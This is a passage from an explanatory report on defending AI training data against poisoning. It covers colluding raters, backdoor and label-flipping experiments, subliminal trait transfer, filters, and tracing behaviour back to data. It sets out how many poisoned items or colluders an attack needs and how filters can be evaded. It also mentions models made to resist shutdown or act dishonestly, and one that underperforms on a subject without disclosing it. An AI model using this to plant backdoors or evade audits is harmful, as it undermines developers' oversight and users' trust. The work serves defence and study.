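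The method multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is correct only if raters make mistakes independently of each other. Colluders break this assumption. They can earn high weights by rating honestly on other subjects, then use those weights on the one subject they care about. If they outnumber honest raters on that subject, the method may treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and lower the honest raters' weights.

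Annotators' honest mistakes aren't fully independent. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists systematic differences between annotators as an ordinary source of rating errors, and a confusing guideline can mislead hundreds of them in the same way.

Written work usually goes to a separate reviewer instead of a vote. Suppose 5% of writers and 5% of reviewers belong to the same group, and its writers plant something in every item they produce. With random assignment, both the writer and the reviewer would belong to the group for 250 of every 100,000 items. But if honest reviewers recognise only half of what is planted, about 2,600 planted items would pass in total. For written work, a reviewer's ability to recognise planted content therefore matters more than whether the reviewer belongs to the group.

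### What a colluding group controls

Suppose a share p of raters collude, three randomly chosen people rate each item, and honest raters always choose the better answer. The colluders control an item when at least two of the three are theirs, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p) + p³. If p is 5%, this comes to 0.725%, or 725 items in 100,000. Adding raters helps most when the group is small:

| Share of raters who collude | Items controlled per 100,000, one rater each | Three raters each | Five raters each |
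|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 30 | 1 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 725 | 116 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2,800 | 856 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 10,400 | 5,792 |

Independent raters with a 5% error rate would also get 725 majority votes wrong, so an auditor can't use the overall error rate to tell them apart from a colluding group. Searching for pairs of raters who agree suspiciously often wouldn't help much in a large project, because few pairs rate any of the same items. With 10,000 raters and 100,000 items, each person rates 30 items on average, and any two have less than a 1% chance of sharing one.

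The figure of 725 is too low for subjects on which honest people disagree. On 13.5% of items, exactly one of the three raters is a colluder, who decides the result whenever the two honest raters disagree. If honest raters disagree on a quarter of items, the colluders decide about 4,100 items in 100,000. Presumably each of these disputed ratings affects the model less than a clearly wrong rating would.

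Random assignment also keeps the group from concentrating on a target. If 1,000 of the 100,000 items concern one bank, the colluders would hold a majority on only about seven of them. The protection weakens when few people are qualified to rate a subject. If five of 20 banking specialists were colluding, they would hold a majority on about 140 of the 1,000 banking items. A person who assigns items to raters would need only two accomplices to control every item about the bank. Developers should therefore assign the items themselves, or at least check the vendor's assignment log for signs that the assignments weren't random.

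### Experiments with poisoned ratings

Whether 0.7% is enough to change a model depends on the attack. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used poisoned ratings to create a backdoor with a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests in general. *GREAT* (2025) gives a range of 1% to 5% of the data for this and several similar attacks. Later work brought the figure down. According to *SAFER* (2025), one team created backdoors by inserting 0.5% of poisoned preference data, and another manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of the labels that mark the better answer. The voting formula converts these shares into the number of people an attacker would need:

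| Share of preference data poisoned | Where the figure comes from | Colluding raters needed, with three votes per item | Out of 10,000 contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Flipped labels, in *SAFER* | 3.2% | 320 |
| 0.5% | Inserted data, in *SAFER* | 4.1% | 410 |
| 1% | Lower figure in *GREAT* | 5.9% | 590 |
| 5% | Upper figure in *GREAT* | 13.5% | 1,350 |

Raters would find sabotage harder than these shares suggest. The team that needed only 0.3% could choose the labels that would do the most damage when flipped, whereas colluding raters get whatever items they are assigned. Inserting data also requires control over the questions and answers, which writers like Katya have but ordinary raters don't. But flipped labels alone can sometimes create a backdoor. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in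 which a simulated malicious annotator flipped labels, causing the model to write unusually long answers whenever a prompt started with the trigger word.

Theoretical work doesn't give a single threshold for how much data an attacker must poison. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker who adds new items may need a large number of them. But *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows how to turn a poisoned set of ratings into one that has the same effect with fewer flips. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the number of flips in a successful experiment is the minimum needed. The number of planted examples may also matter more than their share of the dataset, as it did in fine-tuning experiments where 50 to 90 were enough.

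Some training methods tolerate wrong ratings, but many of them are not designed for deliberate errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) finds that earlier methods for ratings collected in advance address random noise or changes in the kind of data, while earlier work on deliberate attacks concerns ratings collected during training. A method for random noise can rely on honest ratings outweighing mistakes on every subject, but a group of raters targeting one subject tries to outweigh the honest ratings there.

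### One model behind many raters

It would be difficult to recruit 500 conspirators in a project of 10,000 people and keep them quiet. A corrupt subcontractor who supplies a whole team would have an easier time, as would one person running many accounts. An AI model can have the same effect without any conspiracy or ill intent. If 10% of raters secretly ask the same chatbot which answer is better and follow its advice, its answers determine at least two of the three votes on 2.8% of items, and any slant in the chatbot passes into the ratings. The cheating that Cox reported is therefore a security problem as well as a quality problem.

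Developers also use AI models openly as writers and graders, as Olmo's developers did. An audit should apply the same checks to these models as to human workers: record their identities, give them test questions and have their work independently reviewed. Three copies of one model shouldn't count as three raters, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Models from different companies are a better choice, although they share much of their training data and so probably some of their errors.

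A model might also do worse work on one subject than on others without disclosing it. Test questions on neutral subjects wouldn't reveal this, just as they wouldn't expose a rater who lies only about one bank.

### Keeping the checks secret from the people they check

Banerjee and Aarne recommend compartmentalisation, which means limiting what each person knows. For example, one team might build the spam filter and another the filter for hidden messages, so that no single insider understands every check and can design data to pass them all. In a simpler version of this, the reviewers in the 404 Media investigation were instructed not to tell workers why they suspected AI use, because the workers could then hide it more easily.

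The ByteDance case also supports having a small group investigate and report to someone outside the team. Tian's former colleagues say he took part in the meetings where the team tried to find the cause of the faults. If so, the person responsible could follow the investigation and perhaps mislead it. A small, separate group would have been harder to watch, though it would also have had fewer people who knew the code.

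The main drawback of compartmentalisation is that fewer people know the whole process. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that it slows work down, may lead to worse filters, and concentrates power in the few researchers who do know the whole process. If nobody does, gaps between teams go unnoticed. For example, the spam team may pass a strange document because it isn't spam, and the team looking for hidden messages may never receive it because somebody assumed the spam filter had dealt with it. Secrecy can also keep a bad check from being corrected, because a worker whom a reviewer wrongly accuses of using AI can't point out the mistake without knowing the grounds.

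A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by setting up a small audit group that can see every check, worker code and assignment log but cannot edit data, filters or training code. The group would keep a list of who had checked each batch and for what, and would count a blank entry as a missing check. The teams could still keep the details of their filters from each other. A corrupt auditor could leak those details, so the developer would have to choose the auditors carefully and rotate them. But to plant anything, the auditor would still need an accomplice with access to the data or the software.

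## Checking the content with filters, AI reviewers and statistical tests

Planted text can come from a trusted vendor with an accurate record, so an auditor also has to test the content. Every test depends on some sign of planting. The simplest sign is a match with an item already identified as planted. Others are odd wording, a harmful meaning, and an unusual pattern in the numbers a model computes when it processes the text. Nearly all published evaluations of these tests used small datasets.

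### Matches with known items

An auditor with a collection of planted documents can hash them and look for the same hashes in a new dataset. False alarms are practically impossible, but an attacker can defeat the match by changing one character. A looser comparison splits each text into overlapping runs of five words and counts how many runs two texts share. A 500-word document has 496 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters five. The two versions then share 491 of their 501 distinct runs, or 98%.

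Olmo's developers ran exact and looser comparisons on billions of documents to remove copies, so matching is feasible at pretraining scale. Getting a list of planted items is harder, because a developer who finds some may prefer not to say so. Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies would share intelligence about threats. It could also circulate the hashes of planted documents. Even a complete list would only help against attacks that somebody had already discovered.

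### Odd wording

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it can reveal gibberish. Ordinary prose might have a perplexity of 20, while tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 have a perplexity of about 100,000 or higher, because no model can predict them. The documents in the 250-document experiment, which switched to random tokens partway through, would be easy to find this way.

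A short trigger is harder to find. Replacing ten tokens of a 1,000-token document with random ones raises its perplexity only from 20 to about 22. An auditor can instead measure the perplexity of short stretches, and a 20-token stretch that contains all ten random tokens has a perplexity of about 1,400. But serial numbers, chemical names and foreign quotations also have high perplexity. An attacker may not need odd text, since the more successful trigger in the experiments by Hu and colleagues was an ordinary-looking file path.

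Word-frequency tests compare how often each word appears in a suspect dataset and in a clean one, then flag the items that contain overrepresented words. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that both these tests and AI reviewers stop conventional planted data.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, checked fine-tuning datasets that changed a model's preferences, for instance toward pandas or Ronald Reagan. A keyword search found nothing, and neither did OpenAI's GPT-4o when they asked it to judge the meaning of the data. However, people and models had already removed every item with a recognisable reference to the target of the preference, so the two checks had little left to find.

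### Harmful meaning

A classifier learns to recognise harmful text from labelled examples. An AI reviewer is a language model that follows written instructions about what to look for. Either can catch a dangerous command in fluent text, which a test of wording would miss.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports error rates for AI agents that screen fine-tuning jobs, in which customers train a company's model on their own data. The agents inspect the customer's dataset and the model before and after training. They caught 50% of malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If their misses are independent, an attacker who submits two malicious jobs has a 75% chance of getting at least one through. An auditor with only the dataset would probably do worse, because the agents could also query the trained model.

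People may recognise even less. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which human readers identified only 4.45% of the planted code samples. An auditor relying on such readers would need a random sample about 22 times as large as if they recognised all the planted code.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether reviewers could tell what a dataset would do to a model. They used 64 datasets of about 150 examples each. Most read like ordinary post-training data, but training on them changed a model's behaviour in an unrelated way, for example by making it resist shutdown. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read examples from the datasets and chose from a list of eight behaviours. In 63% of trials, they chose one that the dataset produced.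 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours.

The 86% score overstates how good the model was at this. In 57% of trials, the model named the behaviour that Ye and colleagues had intended, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for chance. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets produced. Someone who always gave that answer, without reading anything, would have scored about 67%, which is higher than the researchers' score.

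The task was also easier than a real audit because the reviewers knew that every dataset had a side effect and could choose from a list. The test included no harmless datasets, so Ye and colleagues could not measure false alarms. In a larger collection of 6,575 datasets, an AI reviewer had to write four guesses of its own for each dataset, and for 19% of the datasets no guess matched the intended behaviour. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones at predicting side effects.

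Developers can also create such side effects by accident. Ye and colleagues mention a set of business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest when Anthropic trained the model on it. The effect was discovered only after deployment. Nothing suggests that anyone planted it, but a developer that misses an accidental side effect could miss a planted one too.

### Items that cluster inside a model

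As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into a list of numbers, called a representation. Texts that the model treats alike get similar numbers. A model that has learned a trigger may therefore give all the items that contain it similar representations, far from those of other items. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a test based on this idea for image classifiers:

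1. Train a model on the doubtful dataset.
2. Take all items with the same label and record the model's representation of each one, x₁ to xₙ.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their mean, μ.
4. Find v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred representations vary most.
5. Score each item by its squared projection on that direction, ((xᵢ − μ) · v)².
6. Remove the items with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of planted items that seems possible.
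7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then train a new model on what remains.

Suppose a dataset has ten items with the same label, two of them planted, and each representation consists of only two numbers. The mean is (3, 5):

| Items | Representation | After centring | Squared distance from the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harmless | (1, 5) | (−2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| 1 harmless | (3, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
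| 2 harmless | (2, 5) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 harmless | (2, 4) | (−1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 harmless | (2, 6) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 harmless | (2, 1) | (−1, −4) | 17 | 1 |
| 1 harmless | (2, 9) | (−1, 4) | 17 | 1 |
| 2 planted | (7, 5) | (4, 0) | 16 | 16 |

The variance is 4.2 for the first number and 3.4 for the second, and the two numbers are uncorrelated. The direction of greatest variance is therefore (1, 0), and each item's score is the square of its first centred number. The planted items score highest. An auditor who expects at most two planted items removes the three highest-scoring items, including a harmless one with a score of 4. Ranking by distance from the mean would have put two harmless items above the planted ones.

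The test fails when there is only one planted item. The first number's variance falls to 2.7 and the second's rises to 3.8, so the direction of greatest variance becomes (0, 1). The planted item's second number equals the average, so it scores 0. The harmless items at (2, 1) and (2, 9) score 16, so the auditor removes them instead.

Success therefore depends on how far apart the two groups are, how much each varies, and what share of the items is planted. Tran and colleagues proved that the test separates the groups if

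‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Here μ_D and μ_W are the mean representations of the harmless and planted items, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, and ε is the planted share. "Separates" means that, for some threshold, less than a fraction ε of the harmless items lie above it and less than a fraction ε of the planted items lie below it. The test can also succeed when the condition doesn't hold, as in the ten-item example.

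By this formula, the two means must be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of the items are planted, and about 24 if 1% are. For 250 planted documents among 10 billion, the gap would have to be about 15,500 standard deviations, so the guarantee is useless for a whole web corpus. The test requires planted items to make up a sizeable share of the data, but a backdoor may need only a fixed number of them. An auditor can raise the share by testing small batches separately. Ninety planted examples would be only 0.004% of Olmo's 2.25 million example answers, but 4.5% of a 2,000-item batch from one vendor.

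Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 altered images in one class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 images per class. In most of the results they highlight, fewer than ten planted images remained after one round of removal, although 57 remained in the worst case. The backdoor's success rate fell to within about one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean images. The test still worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied class. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because pretraining text is far more varied than even the merged class and has no labels by which to group documents.

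Le and colleagues retested the method on models that summarise Python functions. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples, using three kinds of trigger. Every backdoor worked completely without a defence. With the settings earlier researchers had used, the method stopped all three attacks at 1%, but four of the six attacks at 5% and 10% still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

This seems to contradict the theory, which predicts that a larger planted share is easier to detect. One reason may be that even a good filter leaves more planted items behind when there are more to begin with. Le and colleagues found that the proportion of clean items in the remaining data was a much better guide to whether the backdoor survived than the proportion of planted items removed, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31 respectively. An auditor should therefore ask how many planted items a filter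 may have left, as well as what fraction it catches.

The usual settings were not the best available in six of the nine cases. Choosing the best of 28 settings for each of those six would have cut the attacks' success rate by 42 percentage points on average. But the best settings differed between small and large attacks, and an auditor doesn't know the size of the attack in advance. Each of the 28 settings also removed 10% or 15% of the data, so when only 1% was planted, at least 9% of the harmless examples were removed too. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, one of the three attacks that planted 1% of the data remained fully effective even with improved settings.

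### Predicting what a dataset will do

Spectral signatures require a model that has already trained on the suspect data. Other methods use an existing model to predict how training on the data would change it. One uses Anthropic's persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Given a written description of a trait, a program collects the model's representations when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the averages of these two sets of representations.

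To screen a dataset, the auditor measures how far each example's representation differs from the base model's own along the vector. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and an example differs by (2, 1). Its score is (3 × 2 + 4 × 1)/5 = 2. A high score suggests that training on the example would push the model toward the trait. According to the textbook, this can catch examples that AI content filters miss. But the auditor has to name the trait first, and a vector for dishonesty might miss a planted preference for one bank.

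Wang and colleagues look at the dataset as a whole. They average the representations of its examples, add a multiple of that average to the model's representations while it answers test questions, and see how the answers change. This took roughly a fifth of the computing time needed to fine-tune the model and test it. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers that named each target were:

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
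|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The first two predictions are good. The third has the right direction but gives little indication that the model would name Reagan almost every time. The fourth has the wrong direction, but the planted bias may not be why New York nearly disappeared from the answers, since the same thing happened after training on ordinary data. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the truth, an auditor who doesn't know the truth couldn't choose the strength that way.

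Every example in these datasets carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed datasets would be harder. An average shifts in proportion to the share of planted examples, so if only 1% carried the bias, the signal would be about a hundredth as strong. This kind of test is therefore better at detecting covert planting, which seems to need a large share of the data, than a handful of overt items.

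### Traits in unrelated text

The clearest example of the limits of testing content is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A model learns subliminally when it acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete every output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal. A filter that examined the lists one by one would find no harmful meaning in them.

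The trait normally transfers only if the teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both started from the same parameters. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a proof by Cloud and colleagues that, in this case, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. Draganov and colleagues note that hardly any of the trait transferred when the student was a Qwen model and the teacher was GPT-4o.

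The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained all the parameters. It also varied with the size of the matrices, called their rank. A Qwen model that normally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Without the standing instructions that had accompanied every training example, the rate never rose much above 13%.

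This suggests that subliminal learning is less dangerous for developers who retrain every parameter. But Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there.

A trait can also pass through ratings. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model picked up an AI judge's hidden preference after training only on its own outputs, each scored by that judge. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that some traits were easy to find in the trained student but not by screening the data before training, while another kind stayed hidden even in the student.

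Using a different base model doesn't block every hidden effect. Ye and colleagues developed their datasets on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets changed the behaviour of all five other models tested, two of which were Llama models. Draganov and colleagues found that even filters given a full description of what to look for missed some planted data.

### Small datasets and web-scale ones

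Most of these experiments used fine-tuning data, and few of them measured false alarms in a way that would help someone audit a web corpus:

| Test | Data | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo's ordinary filters, tested by Graf and colleagues | Pages from a web crawl | 92.8% of pages with natural comments |
| Auditing agents | Fine-tuning jobs | 1% of harmless jobs |
| Spectral signatures, tested by Le and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples of Python code | At least 9% of harmless examples when 1% were planted |
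| Reviewers in the study by Ye and colleagues | 64 fine-tuning datasets of about 150 examples | Not measured |
| Prediction method of Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning datasets, one with 8,747 examples | None reported, with thresholds that varied by model and task |

Only the first row involves pretraining data, and those filters rejected hostile and natural comments at nearly the same rate.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied models of 6.9 billion parameters at pretraining scale and found that the mix of pretraining text about AI affected their later behavior. It did not test whether an auditor could detect a harmful mix.

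A large American research programme on backdoors, which an intelligence research agency began in 2020, did not cover searching a corpus for planted data. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations never see the data behind the models they use. They call it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. They also found that methods for detecting backdoors in one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often fail in another, such as language processing, which is a further reason not to rely on the older image results.

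### Comparing whole batches

Counts can reveal a slant that no single item shows. Suppose a vendor usually sends batches of 5,000 answers, and about 100 answers (2%) in each batch recommend a certain bank. By chance alone, this number would vary with a standard deviation of about 10. A batch with 140 recommendations would be four standard deviations above the average, even if every answer in it read naturally.

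The auditor needs trustworthy earlier batches for comparison and has to count many subjects, because the target is unknown. With 10,000 subjects and an alarm at two standard deviations, chance would produce about 230 false alarms. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations would usually eliminate them, but would miss an attacker who added only 20 recommendations. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on whole datasets with provenance records and audits of the trained model.

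Egan and colleagues compare datasets to detect a hidden trait without having to guess what it is. They take several datasets that one suspect model generated for different tasks and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each. Different tasks teach different skills, so most of the parameter changes vary between datasets, but a hidden trait should shift the parameters in the same direction each time.

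The estimate of the trait's direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and S measures how the changes vary and correlate across datasets. If changes in different directions are uncorrelated, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. A skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 gets a value of 0.4, while a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 gets 100. The trait therefore dominates the estimate even though its average change is much smaller.

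In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, Egan and colleagues recovered hidden animal preferences this way. When they exaggerated the estimated direction, the model began to mention the animal in unrelated answers, which revealed the trait. The formula always produces some direction, so an auditor has to check whether it corresponds to a trait. The method also requires a separate training run for each dataset, which is practical for post-training data but not for pretraining data.

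### Choosing which models produce the data

Since subliminal learning normally requires a shared base model, a developer can reduce the risk by using models from other families to write and rate examples. Olmo's developers did this, probably for other reasons, when they had two Chinese reasoning models write most of the example answers. Developers who train new models with their own older or larger ones would have to audit each model that generates training data first. Both kinds of developer need to record which model wrote each item, or they can't enforce any restriction.

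An outside model has drawbacks too. It may pass on biases in a more obvious way, like the political values that Olmo's developers had to filter out, and its owner may reveal little about how it was trained. A developer may have to choose between a familiar model that can pass on hidden traits and a less familiar one that is less likely to.

### Testing the filter with planted items

An auditor can use known test items to measure how much a filter catches, just as with a human reader. If the filter catches all n items, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3/n of similar items. Supporting a true-positive rate of at least 99% therefore takes about 300 test items, all of them caught, and supporting 99.9% takes about 3,000.

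Ye and colleagues tested their human reviewers with a dataset that openly displayed one of the eight behaviours, and four of the original 25 researchers did not identify it. They left those four out of the results, so the 63% figure comes from the more attentive reviewers.

Test items should enter the data where an attacker's data would, for instance in a vendor's batch, so that they go through every later step. Somebody outside the filter team should keep a list of the test items' hashes and confirm before training that none remain, or the test could contaminate the dataset. Auditors should repeat the test whenever the filter changes. If the share of test items caught drops from 99% to 60% overnight, somebody has broken the filter or tampered with it.

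A developer's own test items tend to resemble the attacks it had in mind. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. These would test a filter against attacks the developer had not thought of.

### Protecting the filter

In an attack that Banerjee and Aarne imagine taking place in 2028, intruders use stolen credentials to study a company's filters, then flood public code repositories with text that will get past them. The filter's code, its thresholds and the list of test items therefore need as much protection as the training data.

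If the reviewer is a commercial model, an attacker may not have to steal anything, because anyone can buy access to the same model and test texts on it. These tests are less useful if the developer keeps the reviewer's instructions secret, and an attacker has even less to test against if the developer trains its own reviewer privately.

Detailed feedback can help a dishonest vendor get past a filter, just as it can help a worker hide AI use. A reasonable compromise is to explain ordinary quality faults item by item and keep the results of the security checks private.

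## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data

A filter that runs before training has to check for every kind of planted content, because nobody knows how the data will affect the model. Once someone has seen the trained model misbehave, an auditor can search for the data responsible for that behaviour. If users notice that a chatbot writes gibberish whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, the auditor can search the corpus for that phrase. If the chatbot keeps recommending one bank, the auditor can at least start with documents that mention the bank.

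Tracing can't begin until somebody has seen the behaviour, so if no tester triggers a backdoor, there is nothing to trace. In the attack that Banerjee and Aarne imagine for 2028, a company takes nine months to discover that its coding agent is compromised. By then its customers have used the agent to write nearly all their new code.

### What would change without an item

Data attribution estimates which training items caused a given behaviour, based on how the model would differ if a particular item had been missing. A developer could measure this directly by retraining the model without the item, but that takes a full training run for each item. The result could also mislead when the content is planted. If 250 planted documents create a backdoor and 249 would have been enough, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they are the entire cause.

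Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the technique from robust statistics and used it to trace a model's predictions to its training data. It calculates what would happen if an item counted slightly more in training. Anthropic describes this as adding another copy of the item to the dataset. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, write the formula as

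dφ/dw_m = −∇φ(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ\*, z_m)

- z_m is the training item, and w_m is the weight it has in training.
- φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer.
- θ\* is the list of the model's parameters at the end of training.
- ℓ is the loss, the model's error on the item.
- ∇ marks a gradient, a list of how much a quantity would change if each parameter rose slightly.
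- H, the Hessian, is a table that records how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

Training on an item changes the parameters in the direction −∇ℓ. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks this change in directions where moving the parameters would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying the result by ∇φ gives the effect of this change on the behaviour.

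Take a model with only two parameters, where ∇φ is (1, 2) and the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. Item A pushes the parameters by (2, 1), so its influence is 1 × 2/4 + 2 × 1/1 = 2.5. Item B pushes by (4, 0), so its influence is 1 × 4/4 = 1. Two cheaper measures leave out the Hessian. The dot product multiplies the push by ∇φ directly, and cosine similarity compares only their directions:

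| Item | Push | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| B | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

The dot product scores the two items equally, because it gives B's large push in a stiff direction as much weight as A's smaller push in a looser one. Cosine similarity happens to rank them correctly here.

The influence function formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a language model. Koh and Liang found that approximations could still be informative where the theory breaks down. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several later studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

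### Cost and cheaper substitutes

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store. A common approximation, EK-FAC, handles the model's layers separately and replaces each layer's part of the matrix with smaller matrices. Researchers have used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters. It still requires a gradient for every training item under suspicion. According to *Traceprop* (2026), preparing for attribution takes one or two extra passes through the training set, which often takes more compute than the fine-tuning did. Training computes these gradients anyway and then discards them, so a developer who logs compressed versions during training can avoid the extra passes.

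Other methods skip the Hessian. Paulo and colleagues found that the cosine similarity of gradients worked nearly as well as EK-FAC and was much faster. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal representations, gave competitive results and were about 20 times faster than the fuller method.

The simplest substitute for gradient methods is to search the corpus for text the model has produced. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the two approaches measure different things. A text match can show that the model memorised a passage, while a gradient score estimates how much a training item affected a behaviour, even if the item shares no wording with the output. For a planted trigger phrase, text matching is probably the better tool.

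Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested a case where word search does worse. They replaced names in the training data, for instance Microsoft with Google, so that the supporting documents shared less wording with the question. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a standard word search placed 31% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 63% for gradient similarity.

### Tests on planted items

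Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on small datasets with planted examples, then used a prompt that produced the unwanted behaviour to rank the training examples. One dataset had 250 openly harmful examples among 5,000. Another, of the same size, had 250 backdoor examples that began with the trigger "TY". A third had 100 false facts among 1,000 examples. The table gives the share of the 100 top-ranked examples that were planted, for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the time each method took to rank the harmful examples:

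| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor | False facts about silver | Time, LoRA fine-tuning | Time, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 5% | 10% | – | – |
| Influence function | 6% | 5% | 35% | 20 hours | Ran out of memory |
| LESS, a form of gradient similarity | 43% | 9% | 18% | 34 minutes | 140 hours |
| RepT, the team's own method | 100% | 100% | 94% | 22 minutes | 26 minutes |

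RepT compares examples using the model's representation of the end of each prompt and how that representation would have to change to produce the first token of the answer. It needs only about 14 kilobytes per example. If the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, ranking 10 billion of them would take RepT about 860,000 hours on the same hardware, or five weeks on 1,000 such machines. LESS would take 280 million hours.

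The perfect score on the backdoor came from an easy test. Every planted example began with the same two letters, and the auditor already had a prompt containing them, so a text search would have found all 250. Planted examples also made up 5% of the data, so false alarms mattered far less than they would in a web corpus.

Harmless examples that resemble unsafe ones can mislead attribution methods in small datasets too. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, with 1 as a perfect score. On the 8-billion-parameter model, comparing representations scored 0.99 and LESS scored 0.63. When the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.37. The attribution methods had responded to the subject and style of the examples. WildGuard, a harmful-text classifier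 that does not trace influence, barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. Two other attribution methods, including EK-FAC, did not scale to the 8-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because the training data consists of the model's own attempts at a task. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to answer one nonsense word with another by secretly giving extra reward to attempts that did so. Several attribution methods picked out the rewarded attempts more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. The extra reward had made the updates larger at the steps containing those attempts, and the methods had mostly detected the larger updates. Results from trying to single out individual items within a step varied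 from run to run.

The rewarded attempts were nevertheless a real cause of the behaviour. In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining without them reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random attempts made no difference. Retraining without the suspected examples and comparing the result with a random removal therefore gives much stronger evidence than a high attribution score.

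### Behaviours without a few responsible items

Attribution often does badly in that comparison. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 25,000 of its example answers and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% and retrained. For nearly every behaviour except refusing harmful requests, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", so the top 10% had room for all of them.

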